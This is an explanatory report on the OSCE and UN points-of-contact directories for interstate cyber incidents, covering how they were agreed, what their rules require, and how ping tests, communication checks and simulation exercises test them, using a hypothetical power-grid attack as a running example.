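# Points-of-contact directories for cyber incidents between states, and how they are tested

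## What a contact directory is for and how it is tested

A points-of-contact directory for cyber incidents is a list of officials and offices that governments have named so that other governments can reach them when an attack on computer systems crosses a border. Diplomats usually call cyber incidents "ICT incidents", after "information and communications technologies". There are two main directories. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a security body with participating states in North America, Europe and Central Asia, set up its network under a 2013 decision. The United Nations opened a global directory in May 2024. Both are meant to let a government under attack ask the right person in another capital questions before it draws its own conclusions.

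### Why ICT incidents invite misreading

A government whose hospitals or power grid stop working will want to know who did it, but the technical evidence rarely settles that quickly. Pleil (2025), in *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures*, gives several reasons. Attackers send their commands through layers of intermediate servers, so the last machine investigators can see may be in an uninvolved country. They can also plant false clues, such as foreign-language text in the code or pieces of another group's software. Sometimes one group takes over a rival's attack infrastructure and works from there. The people behind an operation may be intelligence officers, criminals or political activists, and some states hire outsiders so that they can deny involvement. The tools are weak evidence too, because criminals, spies and defenders testing their own networks all use the same scanners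 and break-in kits.

The intent behind a cyber operation is as hard to determine as the identity of whoever carried it out. States place hidden access in an adversary's systems long before any open conflict, and to the victim this looks much like ordinary espionage. Self-spreading malware can also damage countries that were not its targets. Governments often keep their suspicions quiet, because they lack technical proof or for political reasons, so mistaken suspicions go uncorrected.

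Pleil notes, however, that no false-flag or similar operation has yet led to an escalation between states. Specialists infer the danger from how the attacks work.

In 2021, a group of government experts at the United Nations agreed that attributing a cyber incident is complex, and that an attack coming from a state's territory does not by itself make that state responsible. The experts asked victims to weigh the incident's technical features, its scale, its wider context and the results of consultations between the states concerned. Consultation is therefore part of the evidence, and to consult each other, states need someone to contact on the other side.

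### Confidence-building measures, contacts and directories

A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a voluntary step that states take to reduce the risk of misreading one another. The idea took shape in the Cold War, and the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 was the first agreement to set out its aims formally. Typical military examples are advance notice of troop movements and invitations to observe exercises. CBMs are not legally binding, though a government that ignores one may damage its reputation. They can slow escalation toward a war that nobody intended, but they do not stop a government that wants war.

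Many military confidence-building measures (CBMs) rely on verification, which is hard to apply to cyber capabilities. Inspectors can count tanks, but malware can be copied at will, and a state that opened its networks to inspection would expose its own weak points. Pleil explains that states have so far adopted cyber CBMs without dedicated verification mechanisms and rely on exchanging information and talking to each other. This helps explain why contact directories matter so much in this field. Dominioni (2026), in *Confidence-building measures*, describes the global directory as the central anchor of the UN's CBM talks between 2021 and 2025, and it is first on the list of eight global CBMs that those talks produced.

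A point of contact (POC) is an official or office that a state names to send and receive messages about ICT incidents. A diplomatic contact, usually in the foreign ministry, handles the political side; the OSCE prefers the word "policy" to "diplomatic". A technical contact handles the technical facts and usually sits in a cyber agency or the national computer emergency response team (CERT), also called a computer security incident response team (CSIRT). In *Operationalizing a Directory of Points of Contact for Cyber Confidence-Building Measures*, Dominioni (2023) found no agreed definition of "technical" and included legal specialists in the category, such as a police cybercrime unit.

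A directory is a list of contact details, and a network is such a list with additions such as meetings, exercises or a dedicated channel. Officials often use the two words interchangeably, but they differ in practice. The OSCE supplements its list with annual meetings, regular tests, study visits and online sessions with experts, and OSCE material refers to a community of cyber experts. The UN directory is closer to a plain list, although its contacts held a first meeting on the day it opened.

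Both differ from a leaders' hotline such as the one Moscow and Washington agreed to in 1963, which was a direct line between two heads of government meant to keep an accident or miscalculation from starting a nuclear war. A directory lets working-level officials from many states contact one another, mostly by ordinary telephone and email. Part of their job is to find out whether an incident needs a leader's attention.

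### A power company in state A

Suppose that at 2 a.m. on a Saturday, circuit breakers start opening across a power company's grid in state A, and a large city goes dark. The company's engineers see that someone outside is sending commands into the control network. They call A's national CERT, whose analysts trace the traffic to a group of rented servers in state B but don't know who is controlling them. B's government may be running the operation, a gang may be preparing a ransom demand, or another country's intelligence service may have rented the servers with a stolen credit card. A and B have a border dispute, and A's ministers are already awake.

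The duty officer at A's CERT logs on to the UN directory, a password-protected website that the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) manages. Under the rules that UN member states agreed in 2023, technical and diplomatic contacts each communicate with their counterparts, so she looks for B's technical entry. If B has filled in every field, she finds an agency, a name, a telephone number, an email address and the contact's working languages. If A and B both belonged to a regional organisation with its own directory, she could use that instead.

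The 2023 rules include an optional script for the first message. The officer calls or emails, gives her name and affiliation, and describes the incident as fully as she can. She asks for further information, leaves her contact details and says how urgent the matter is. She also proposes a channel for the rest of the exchange and names the agency in A that will handle the incident from then on. In the power-company case, she would give the addresses of the servers and the times of the commands, and ask whether B can find out who rents the machines, preserve their records and cut them off. The directory holds contact details but does not carry messages, so anything confidential goes through a channel that both sides accept.

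B's contact can answer on the substance at once if he knows anything. More probably he replies that his team will look into it, estimates when he will have more, settles the channel and names the responsible agency on his side. Even that short reply is very useful to A, because it confirms that somebody in B is looking at the servers. B risks little by sending it, because under the rules acknowledging a message does not mean agreeing with its contents, and notifying a state that its territory is being misused does not mean accusing it of the act. The 2021 expert group had already written down both principles, and said it expected the notified state to acknowledge receipt and make every reasonable effort to help. Without these principles, B's lawyers would have good grounds to advise silence. B may still choose to say very little, since each state decides for itself how to respond and shares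 information only voluntarily.

Meanwhile, A's diplomatic contact telephones B's. They do not deal with the server records. A's diplomat explains what A has and has not established, and asks what B's government knows. If the answers are unsatisfactory, either diplomat can take the matter to more senior officials. By noon, B's technical team reports that whoever rented the servers was connecting from state C, so the duty officer in A returns to the directory to find a contact there.

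The exchange could easily have gone worse. B may have no entry, because participation is voluntary; Pleil puts the number of states with contacts at about 120 in mid-2025, out of 193 UN members. B's entry may list the email address of someone who left the job two years ago. The message may arrive but go unread until Monday. A contact may answer within minutes but be a junior official in a minor agency, without the authority to instruct the hosting company or wake a minister. States can submit their entries in any of the UN's six official languages, with an unofficial English translation encouraged, but the two duty officers may still have no language in common.

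Most of these failures are familiar to the people who run such lists. For the 2023 study, Dominioni reviewed ten existing directories and networks, in fields from small arms to cybercrime, and ranked the problems that experts and practitioners described in ten interviews. The most common complaint was outdated contact details. Next came states that lacked the means or the political will to name a contact, then contacts who did not respond. After these came problems inside national administrations, where officials left without a handover or contacts had too little standing. The ranking is rough because it rests on only ten interviews, and the study did not try to measure how well any of the directories works. The ranking does not include language problems, even though only one of the ten directories specified a particular working language. Six accepted all the official languages of their organisation,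 and in three others people expected English.

### Three kinds of test

Real incidents would be the best evidence of whether a directory works, but Dominioni found that the secretariats managing directories often have no data on how much states use them. Pleil reports that the OSCE Secretariat does not track use either. Testing provides some of the missing evidence.

The simplest method is the ping test, in which the directory's manager writes to every contact and asks for confirmation of receipt within a set time. The name comes from computing, where a ping measures how long a packet of data takes to reach another machine and get a response. The UN's 2023 rules provide for a ping test every six months and allow 48 hours for the reply, though according to Dominioni, UNODA's email asked for an answer within 24 hours. If no answer comes, the manager tries to reach the state's authorities by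 other means and get the entry corrected. A reply proves that the address works and that somebody reads the mail, but not that this person understands the role or could get anything done.

In the OSCE's usage, a communication check can require more of contacts than a ping test does, though UN documents sometimes use the term for the ping test itself. In the easiest version, contacts only have to confirm their details within 24 hours, which is effectively a ping test. In the hardest, they receive an incident scenario that crosses several borders and have 48 hours to deal with it. They have to find colleagues in other agencies at home and write to their counterparts abroad, so a good result is evidence that there is a working organisation behind the address.

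In a simulation exercise, contacts rehearse by exchanging messages about an invented incident. UN member states wanted theirs to give officials practice with the directory and a better understanding of how the diplomatic and technical roles differ. The first was held online in March 2025, with scenarios set across time zones. These exercises are training as much as testing, and they can expose confusion that a ping test cannot, about who should write to whom and what a usable request contains. But participants have set aside the time and expect the messages, so their performance is weak evidence of whether anyone would answer an unexpected call, and no evidence about the states that did not take part.

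The table sets the three designs against the five ways in which A's call for help could fail.

| What goes wrong | Ping test | Communication check with a scenario | Simulation exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| B has no entry | Cannot detect it | Cannot detect it | Cannot detect it |
| The address is old | Detects it | Detects it | Detects it only if organisers use the addresses in the directory |
| Nobody replies | Detects it once the deadline passes | Detects it once the deadline passes | Poor guide, since participants expect the messages |
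| The contact has no authority | Cannot detect it | May detect it, if the task needs other agencies | May detect it, though nobody has to give a real order |
| No shared language | Rarely detects it, since one line is enough | Detects it if states must write to each other | Detects it if participants use their normal working languages |

The top row is the same for every method because the manager can write only to contacts that states have named. A contact can also pass a ping test but answer too slowly for an emergency. An answer after 20 hours passes under either deadline, but in the power-company case the city would by then have been dark since the previous night.

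## The OSCE network and its communication checks

The OSCE network is the older of the two main directories, and OSCE staff have been testing it since 2016. It rests on a single paragraph. On 3 December 2013 the OSCE's Permanent Council, in which all 57 participating states take decisions by consensus, adopted eleven cyber confidence-building measures as Decision 1106. The eighth of them, CBM 8, deals with points of contact. The Council repeated the paragraph in Decision 1202 of March 2016, when it added five more measures. As Pleil recounts, the states chose in 2017 to adopt no further measures for the time being and to concentrate on carrying out the sixteen they had. (The UN's own CBM 8 is about public-private partnerships and has nothing to do with contacts.)

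### The text of CBM 8

Only two of the four sentences in CBM 8 contain the word "voluntarily". Under the text published in Decision 1202 (OSCE, 2016), each state "will nominate a contact point" for communication and dialogue on ICT security. It will "voluntarily provide contact data" for the official bodies that already manage incidents. It will update its contact information every year and report any change within thirty days. It will also voluntarily set up ways of communicating quickly "at policy levels of authority", so that officials can raise a concern at the national security level.

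The two promises not marked as voluntary are mostly clerical. A state could keep them by naming one desk officer in its foreign ministry and confirming the name once a year. In the power-company case, A needs the telephone number of B's incident team and, if the incident gets worse, a quick route to B's senior officials, but both are covered only by the voluntary promises. The paragraph does not require a contact to answer messages, and it sets no rules on office hours, languages or tests. Because states have thirty days to report a change, an entry can be wrong for a month without the state breaking its promise.

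Like other CBMs, even the firmer promises are not legally binding, but the OSCE's *Our mandate on cyber/ICT security* points out that all 57 states made a political commitment to adhere to them. A state therefore breaks a commitment if it names no point of contact, but not if it withholds its CERT's number.

*Initial Successes in Cyber Diplomacy Are Already Visible* (2019), published in Controversies in Military Ethics & Security Policy, is an interview with Matthias Friese, a German navy captain who handled cyber questions at his country's mission to the OSCE. Friese argued that free agreement is the essence of a confidence-building measure, so its voluntary nature is no shortcoming, and noted that the foreign ministers of all 57 states had endorsed the measures in Hamburg in 2016. His argument is more convincing about joining the network than about answering requests. A state that joined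 under pressure might well list a switchboard, so voluntary membership probably does improve the entries. But during an incident, a duty officer needs another state's contact to reply that night, perhaps when that state would rather not, and CBM 8 leaves the decision to reply entirely to that state.

Several other measures depend on the contacts. Under CBM 3, states consult each other when an ICT incident threatens to cause political or military tension. CBM 13 concerns secure and authorised channels for such exchanges. Under CBM 16, states can use the CBM 8 contacts as one of the protected channels for sharing information about software vulnerabilities.

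*Promoting Cyber Stability between States* (Radicevic, 2018) describes measures 3, 8 and 13 as a triangle that settles who starts which procedure, how and when. Radicevic, an OSCE official writing in a personal capacity, gives an example similar to the power-company one, in which a massive attack hits state A's energy infrastructure and the traffic comes from state B. A's officials first check what B has disclosed about its cyber capabilities and activities on the OSCE's platforms. If the attack doesn't match those disclosures, it becomes more likely that someone routed it through B or launched it without B's direct knowledge. Meanwhile, the two states' contacts exchange information, ask each other for help and plan a joint response.

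The comparison with B's disclosures is a weak test because a government preparing a covert attack has little reason to upload a description of its tools. B's contact could also lie on the telephone, but A could then check specific statements, such as who rented a server and when, against its own records.

### The online list and the encrypted network

The OSCE's Transnational Threats Department, part of its Secretariat in Vienna, runs the list. The OSCE (2022) told a UN meeting that the Secretariat maintains the database and gives states their logins, and that the closed platform makes officials confident enough to share personal contact details. This helps outside office hours, when a mobile number is more useful than a ministry's general address. The nominees are "policy and/or technical" contacts, so a state that has named only one kind still counts as taking part.

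The list is part of a wider online workspace. According to an OSCE booklet published in October 2023 for the tenth anniversary of the measures, states use the workspace to edit their own country profiles, enter their contacts' names and details, and share laws, cybersecurity strategies and threat assessments. Radicevic's state A would consult these disclosures. Pleil found that the platform held more than 200 documents by 2019 but that use has declined somewhat in recent years. This decline is in the exchange of documents, and officials may still look up each other's numbers as often as before.

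Despite its similar name, the OSCE Communications Network is separate from the list. It carries messages, which the list does not, and it comes from arms control. According to the OSCE's *Communications Network*, the Netherlands set the system up in 1992, and it now has around 150 end-user stations in almost all of the 57 capitals. Each station is a PC with a device that encrypts all traffic to and from the servers in Vienna over the internet. States use one application to send formal messages under several arms control agreements and, now, the cyber measures, and another to submit their annual figures on military forces. Governments that distrust one another have thus been sending sensitive information over the system for three decades.

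In 2013 the states agreed to explore using the network for cyber incidents, but by Pleil's account they approved this only in 2017, after extensive consultations. Early in 2019 Friese said that officials were still working out the practical arrangements. Pleil reports that a growing number of connected states now use the network for cyber matters, mainly to send each other threat reports. The OSCE reported that the network's "continued development and use" was still a topic for discussion when the contacts met in June 2026.

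The network would give the duty officer in the power-company case something the list does not, a confidential way to send server records to a country she has no other secure link with. She may not have direct access to it, though, because the stations connect foreign, defence and digital ministries, military verification agencies and digital agencies, and the arrangement differs from state to state. If her CERT has no station, she needs a colleague elsewhere to send the message. The OSCE describes the system as accessible around the clock, but someone in B must also be at the terminal to read the message.

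### Membership, meetings and money

Nearly all participating states have now named a contact. Only about 60% had done so in 2015. Friese put the number at 54 states at the start of 2019, and by 2020 it had reached 56 of 57, where it has stayed. In its 2022 statement, the OSCE credits the increase to the Secretariat's outreach and training. Pleil cites a support project called *Strengthening the Work of the CBM 8 Points of Contact Crisis Communication Network* as an example of that work. But the project had a different main purpose, and it began on 1 January 2019, when 54 states already had a contact, so it can account for very little of the growth.

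According to OSCE's *Strengthening the Work of the Confidence-Building Measure 8 Point of Contact*, the project aims to turn a directory into an active community of professionals and policymakers. The OSCE acknowledges on the same page that the network has "significant untapped potential", even though nearly every state has joined. Cybil's *OSCE CBM8 Crisis Prevention and Communications Network*, an entry in a public database of cyber capacity-building projects, records the original plan to hold expert meetings, arrange country visits between states that are not like-minded, and make communication checks more frequent and wider in scope. The organisers expected to finish in December 2023, but the OSCE now gives the end date as 31 December 2026.

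The project's eight-year budget is 1,007,089, presumably in euros, the currency of the OSCE's accounts, or about 126,000 a year. The project's outline page, also titled *Strengthening the Work of the Confidence-Building Measure 8 Point of Contact*, lists Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Slovakia and the United States as donors. The reliance on donors fits Decision 1202, in which the OSCE (2016) promised states the department's help only on request and "within available resources". The project's listed activities include communication checks, but these started more than two years before the project, so they need not stop when it ends.

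The contacts first met in Vienna in 2019. The OSCE calls the meetings annual, although the one in June 2026 was only the sixth in eight years. During the pandemic, the Secretariat instead organised online sessions with experts on subjects the contacts had suggested. At the June 2023 meeting, the Secretariat surveyed the contacts anonymously about the UN's planned directory. According to the list that the OSCE (2023) gave UN delegates, the questions included whether states would name the same person for both directories and whether they would accept the automatic transfer of their details.

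At the June 2024 meeting, the Netherlands' national cybersecurity centre ran an exercise in which participants mapped the organisations involved in cybersecurity in their own countries and compared the results. Szilvia Tóth, the OSCE's cyber security officer, told the OSCE at the time that the network was "not simply a virtual phonebook" but a living community whose members share information and help each other. The OSCE reported that the 2025 meeting dealt with cooperation between policy and technical staff. At the two-day meeting in 2026, the contacts discussed the UN's new permanent body on ICT security on the first day and their own network on the second.

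Attendance has fallen. The table puts the published figures on membership and attendance side by side.

| Date | Measure | States, out of 57 |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | At least one contact on the list | About 34 |
| January 2019 | At least one contact on the list | 54 |
| 2020 | At least one contact on the list | 56 |
| October 2023 | At least one contact on the list | 56 |
| June 2024 | Took part in the annual meeting | 51 (86 people) |
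| June 2025 | Took part in the annual meeting | 41 (69 people) |
| June 2026 | Took part in the annual meeting | 41 (63 people) |

The number of states attending dropped by ten between the 2024 and 2025 meetings and then held steady, while the number of people attending kept falling. The OSCE's reports on the meetings give no reason. Travel budgets, the date or politics could each explain the decline, and states that stayed away may still answer email from other contacts. In each of the last two years, about a quarter of the states on the list sent nobody to the main event meant to build a community among the contacts.

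Study visits involve fewer people but give them more time together. In a March 2023 statement to the UN, the OSCE (2023) described a 2019 visit in which contacts from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Mongolia met their counterparts and various national authorities in the Czech Republic and Slovakia. On a later visit, contacts from Eastern Europe, South-Eastern Europe and the South Caucasus spent five days in the Netherlands. The OSCE reported that they attended a workshop on how states attribute cyber operations and practised drafting a diplomatic response to a real incident. One of them, Emina Merdan of Bosnia and Herzegovina's foreign ministry, had just joined the network. Meeting counterparts in person for a week is probably more useful to a new contact than a login, at least until those counterparts change jobs.

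### The communication checks

The first communication check took place in November 2016, according to the timeline in the OSCE's anniversary booklet. The OSCE reported in an infographic that 48 states responded, the fastest in 6 minutes, and that the median response time was 14 hours and 11 minutes.

The 48 states that responded were 84% of the OSCE's 57 participating states. The share of listed states that responded must have been higher, because some participating states had no contact yet. The infographic does not give the number of listed states at the time, but it can be estimated from the booklet. In 2016, 90% of participating states, or about 51, were carrying out at least one of the sixteen measures. Naming a contact is one of those measures, so the list cannot have covered many more than 51 states, and roughly 94% or more of the listed states must have responded. This estimate assumes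 that the 90% figure describes the situation around the time of the check. It is also not quite a response rate in the usual sense, because the OSCE set no deadline and the 48 may include late replies.

That is a high response rate for a first attempt, but the response times are less encouraging. Radicevic writes that the first few hours of an incident are the most important and also the most confused, yet half of the states that responded took longer than 14 hours. If A's officer had written at 2 a.m. and B had taken the median time to reply, she would have heard back shortly after 4 p.m. The median also excludes the nine states that did not respond. On the other hand, people may answer a routine test more slowly than a telephone call about a blackout. Response times also depend on the hour and day of the message and on whether the contacts were warned in advance, and the infographic covers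 none of these.

The Secretariat has usually run two checks a year, which would make about twenty by now. They range from simple tests of whether contacts respond to incident scenarios involving several states. Pleil reports that in the harder checks, contacts use the online platform and standard templates to exchange information, much as they would in a real case.

Published accounts differ on the deadlines. Pleil gives 48 hours for the complex scenarios. In its March 2023 statement, the OSCE said its exercises always request confirmation of receipt, ideally within 24 hours, and that the recommended time for a substantive answer is usually 72 hours. The limit may have changed between 2023 and 2025, or it may vary with the task. The OSCE asks for the early confirmation because it reassures the sender without committing the recipient to anything, as it does under the UN's rules.

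The figures from November 2016 appear to be the only ones the OSCE has made public. The Secretariat gives participating states anonymised reports on participation and response times, in writing and at meetings of the working group that oversees the measures. Pleil describes the response rate as good overall but gives no figure or source. In its statements to the UN of December 2022 and March 2023, the OSCE explained how the checks work but reported no rates.

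Without newer figures, nobody outside the OSCE can tell whether the network has become more reliable in ten years. With 56 states on the list, a "good" rate might mean 55 replies or 48, and 48 would be no improvement on the first check. An overall rate would also obscure differences between tasks. If nearly every state confirms a telephone number but only half can work through a cross-border scenario in time, the list is accurate but the organisation behind it is weak. It would also help to know whether the same few states fail to respond every time, which would be much more serious than a few different states missing each check because of holidays or staff changes.

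Participating states know more than outsiders, but because the reports are anonymised, they can learn only how the network performs on average. A government in a crisis needs an answer from a particular neighbour, and it cannot tell from the reports whether that neighbour failed to respond to the checks. Anonymity may be necessary to get every government to accept the tests, since a voluntary network that embarrassed its weakest members could lose them. A government can partly make up for the missing information by occasionally writing to a neighbour's contact about a minor matter and seeing what reply it gets.

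### Russia and Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine, both OSCE participating states, have been in a full-scale war since Russia invaded in February 2022, and a misread cyber incident would be most dangerous in this sort of relationship. The list of contacts covered 56 states by 2020 and 56 in October 2023. The OSCE put the share at 98% in June 2024, which is again 56, and Pleil wrote in December 2025 that all but one state had shared a contact. The OSCE's public material does not name the missing state, but because only one was missing, at least one of Russia and Ukraine was on the list at each of the three dates after the invasion.

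The unchanged total also suggests that neither of them left because of the war. If one had withdrawn after February 2022, the number would have fallen to 55, unless the one state missing in 2020 had since joined. That would be quite a coincidence, so it is more likely that both have been on the list throughout, or that one of them was the missing state all along.

It is hard to tell which states take part, because the results of the checks are anonymous and the reports on the annual meetings give the number of states but no full list. Six states missed the meeting in June 2024, and sixteen missed it in each of the next two years. Pleil writes that "all participating states" engaged constructively in a 2024 exercise on consultations. In OSCE language that phrase normally refers to all 57 members, but here it could mean only those that attended.

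The OSCE (2026) reported that Ukraine was among the eight states represented at its workshop on cybersecurity partnerships with private companies in Chișinău in May 2026. Russia was not, but its absence means little because nearly all the other states came from South-Eastern Europe or its neighbourhood. The workshop was also not part of the contact network. At a UN session in March 2024, two years into the war, the Russian delegate said Moscow had already submitted its technical and diplomatic contacts for the UN directory, according to Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2024), a machine-made transcript. He wanted states to use that directory in good faith and warned against turning confidence-building measures into a tool for interference or sanctions. None of this shows whether a Russian contact would respond to a Ukrainian one.

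### Documented use

The Secretariat learns of real exchanges mostly by chance. At the UN session of March 2024, the OSCE (2024) welcomed an example from Kazakhstan and France of using the network to reach another participating state. The network's manager, who wrote the statement, added that contacts do not usually report their exchanges. The public therefore learns of them from governments that choose to speak about them.

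Kazakhstan's case is the closest to the purpose of CBM 8. Its delegate told the UN that officials had used the OSCE's online portal to ask another state's representatives for information about a cyber incident. In the Digital Watch transcript, he calls this an example of quick coordination, but he does not name the other state, date the incident or say what the answer was. The OSCE's statement adds no detail about the French example, and its wording does not make clear whether France and Kazakhstan were describing the same exchange.

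Pleil documents two more states that have used the network. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Czech Republic used it to warn about malicious cyber activity against hospitals. Germany has used it since May 2022 to share information on major incidents, including the 2023 attack on Südwestfalen-IT, a company that provides computer services to local governments in North Rhine-Westphalia.

The Czech and German messages were warnings and reports. They are useful, and they show that officials in both countries remembered the network and thought it worth the effort. But a warning works even if some recipients never open it, and the sender doesn't have to ask anyone an awkward question. The Kazakh request needed a reply from one particular government. On the public record, none of these states was approaching a country it suspected of attacking it.

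Germany and Switzerland led the work on CBM 3 and drew up a formal procedure for requesting information and consultations after an incident. Pleil reports that no state has yet applied CBM 3 in a real case. Officials tested it in a tabletop exercise in 2024 and again in 2025, when they combined it with the points of contact, the Communications Network and the message templates.

The record probably misses both unanswered messages and successful calls. A government whose message went unanswered has little reason to announce it at the UN, and the Czech and German examples come from papers by a group of states that promotes confidence-building measures. A successful call between two hostile governments would be even less likely to become public, because much of its value depends on discretion. Two foreign ministries could also use the list to call each other and resolve a suspicion without invoking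 CBM 3, and the Secretariat would not know.

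## How the UN directory was agreed and what its rules say

The UN directory's rules run to sixteen paragraphs and an appendix, compared with a single paragraph for the OSCE's, but they require less of governments. Unlike an OSCE state, a UN member can decline to name a contact without breaking a commitment. A member that joins the directory can leave every message unanswered without breaking the rules. The UN's 193 governments took ten years to agree on these rules, and probably would not have accepted stricter ones.

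### From a suggestion to a directory

The idea for the directory first appeared in a June 2013 report (A/68/98) by a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), one of several small groups that the UN convened on ICT security. The experts wrote only that states "should consider exchanging information on national points of contact" to improve crisis communication. *Can a Global Contact Network Help Mitigate Cyber Conflict?* (2023), published by the Russian think tank PIR Center, quotes this and other early texts. Its author, Oleg Shakirov, had represented PIR Center at UN talks on the directory.

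The OSCE adopted CBM 8 six months later. At a meeting in July 2026, the OSCE's representative said that members of the expert group had prompted the OSCE's work on such measures, to complement the UN's work, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*.

In 2015, the next expert group (A/70/174) proposed a directory, with contacts "at the policy and technical levels". The proposal was one item on a list of voluntary measures, and nothing came of it until 2021, when the last of the expert groups and the first Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG), which every member state could join, took it up again. The working group called contacts "invaluable in times of crisis" but only encouraged states to keep considering how a global directory might work.

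A second OEWG met from 2021 to 2025 under Burhan Gafoor, Singapore's ambassador to the UN. Dominioni reports that a few states wanted from the start to discuss types of contact, exercises and ping tests, but most states did not support this. At the third session, in 2022, concerns about sovereignty, neutrality and misuse narrowed the talks further. In their first annual report (A/77/275), the states agreed to establish a directory "building on work already done at the regional level", but did not decide how it would run.

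The UN Secretariat then asked governments for their views, and 27 replied. Gafoor circulated draft rules in January 2023 and, after a meeting with delegations, a revised draft on 28 February. Bangladesh's Permanent Mission to the UN called a further version adequately balanced and welcomed its description of the directory as neutral. In July 2023 the states adopted the rules as Annex A of their second annual report (A/78/265). According to Digital Watch's *UN OEWG Secretariat issues call for PoC nomination*, the General Assembly adopted a decision on the working group by consensus, and UNODA then asked member states to name their contacts by 15 April 2024. The directory opened on 9 May.

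### What Annex A says

The United Nations text describes the directory as both a confidence-building measure and a basis for carrying out others. The directory's four main purposes are to increase cooperation between states, improve prevention of and recovery from incidents, help states communicate during "an urgent or significant ICT incident", and reduce tension in a crisis. Annex A does not define an urgent or significant incident. A blackout in a large city surely qualifies, but each government decides for itself whether a wave of fraudulent emails does.

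States may name a diplomatic contact, a technical contact or, "where possible, both". Each contact must be an "authorized national" institution or a person who represents one. The diplomatic contact may come from a national agency responsible for international cooperation. The rules set no minimum rank or office hours and do not require a contact to have the authority to order anything. Every field in the entry is optional, including the telephone number.

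Only governments can see the directory's entries. A state asks UNODA for a login through its mission in New York. The public can see only a web page about the directory's mandate, so outsiders cannot check whether a particular country has named a contact. The rules grant access to states "wishing to participate", but do not specify whether a state must list a contact before it can read the others' entries.

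States may update their entries "on a rolling basis". Unlike the OSCE, the UN sets no time limit for reporting a change, so it depends heavily on the ping test to find stale entries. The test runs every six months, so an entry that goes out of date the day after one test can stay wrong for half a year before the manager notices. The manager can then only encourage the state to correct it.

A technical contact may request information, assistance or "specific action", such as cutting off the rented servers in the power-company case. B may decline any of these requests, and both states must agree to any further cooperation. Contacts have 48 hours to answer UNODA's ping test, but there is no deadline for answering a request for help from a state under attack.

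Contacts should keep their exchanges confidential and pass information to third parties only if both sides agree. Read strictly, this means A's officer needs B's consent before telling the power company or an allied government what B has found on the servers. Annex A also encourages contacts to record everything they exchange, which would help if the two governments later disagreed about who had said what.

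Besides running the website and the ping tests, the UN Secretariat, which includes UNODA, is responsible under Annex A for providing an introductory online tutorial called "POC 101", a paper on the skills contacts need, and e-learning courses. Under the same annex, the chair of the working group was asked to hold a simulation exercise and regular meetings of contacts. The rules do not require UNODA to check whether a nominee is suitable, or to inform states how other states' contacts did in the tests.

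Annex A encourages governments to name the same people in regional directories and the global one, and asks UNODA to explore whether regional directories could pass their updates to it. Every contributor to a regional directory must consent to such a link, so any one of the 56 states on the OSCE's list could block it. The rules also encourage states to look for "synergies" with the directories that CERTs keep, but let them decide what that means.

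The draft in Gafoor (2023) shows what changed in the last months of negotiation.

| Subject | Gafoor's draft, February 2023 | Annex A, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Wider aim | Promote adherence to the UN's agreed framework for responsible state behaviour | No such aim |
| Who may be listed | An institution or "a specific designated individual" | An "authorized national" institution or its representative |
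| CERT networks | The directory complements them without duplicating their work | Their work complements the directory |
| Two kinds of contact | Mentioned, but with no description of their roles | Each communicates with its own counterpart |
| Ping test | Every six months, with no deadline for replies | Every six months, with 48 hours to reply and a follow-up by the manager |
| Acknowledging a message | No rule | Does not imply agreement with the contents |
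| Training and support by states | States "will" provide it | States "could" provide it |
| Review | States "may" review the directory | States "will" review it, with a dedicated meeting in 2024 |

The later text better protects a government that receives a request, but promises less to governments that need training. It is also more practical, because without a deadline it is unclear when a contact has failed a test.

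### What the states disagreed about

Russia set out its position in a concept paper in December 2022. According to PIR Center, Russia wanted two levels of contact, with UNODA keeping the list. It wanted contacts to be politically neutral, to stay in touch whatever the international situation, and to be exempt from other states' sanctions. An official from Russia's national incident response centre presented the plan with a flow chart, in which a request reached the technical contact only if there were no tensions between the two states. Under this procedure, the duty officer's questions about the servers would have gone to the diplomats first because of the border dispute between A and B.

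Russia also wanted the directory to replace public accusations against governments over cyberattacks. At the July 2026 meeting, its delegate called the directory an alternative to "unsubstantiated political attributions". This is a serious argument, because a government can hardly refute an accusation that comes without evidence, but it can check a request that lists addresses and times against its own records. Shakirov had asked in 2023 whether the network would lose its meaning if a state ignored the directory and publicly accused another state it distrusted.

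The United Kingdom gave the opposing view in July 2026, according to the United Nations transcript of the previous day's meeting. A state may decide that the directory is unsuitable if an attack is clearly part of a deliberate campaign by another government, and the directory does not affect its right to accuse that government publicly. Because the contact works for the attacking government, a question would warn that government, and a convincing one might reveal how the victim had traced the attack.

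Russia's argument is strongest when the affected state does not know who is responsible, and Britain's when it does. The text of Annex A favours Britain, because use of the directory is voluntary and states are not asked to consult before making an accusation. Russia did get the word "neutral", UNODA as manager and separate roles for diplomatic and technical contacts, although other states had also proposed some of this. The rules do not cover sanctions or staying in touch during a conflict.

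Other governments worried about sovereignty. Dominioni cites Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo among the states that warned against using confidence-building measures to interfere in countries' internal affairs. The worry has a practical basis in the power-company case, where A is asking B to examine a private firm's computers and give the results to foreigners. If a UN list made such requests routine, failing to reply might start to look like guilt, and countries without forensic specialists would fail to reply most often. However, A can make the same request through its embassy, only more slowly, and B gives up very little by adding a contact number to a closed list. To address the worry, Annex A refers explicitly to non-intervention and gives states the right to decline requests.

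The United States and China were among the states that hesitated at first. Dominioni lists the issues as the UN's capacity, the budget, the directory's relation to existing networks, and sovereignty. In its paper, Russia foresaw no extra cost, but twelve states from several regions, among them Australia, Brazil, Germany and Singapore, wrote that UNODA would need more funding. Annex A contains no budget and does not settle the question. It has the Secretariat prepare training "in partnership with interested States", which presumably includes states willing to pay.

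The same twelve states wanted to build on the regional directories. A government listed at both the OSCE and the UN must keep two entries current, and a departing official may correct only one. But a global directory is the only option for countries whose region has none, or for contact between two states on different continents. Gafoor's January draft included a proposal to explore adding regional entries to the global directory automatically, if all contributors agreed. By February the drafters had replaced this with "technical synergies and regular information updating", which is close to the final wording. The twelve also proposed treating the directory as operational once 50 states had named a contact, but Annex A has no such threshold.

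Germany raised the possibility of adding contacts from outside government later. In the power-company case, calling the company that owns the servers might be the fastest way to stop the attack, and in July 2026 the International Chamber of Commerce told the UN that businesses are often the first to identify new threats. But a company cannot speak for a state, and its staff may work for customers in both countries. The agreed name, a global *intergovernmental* directory, already suggested that contacts would not be companies, and the words "authorized national" seem to exclude them unless a government gives a company an official role. Annex A mentions businesses only as possible partners in training.

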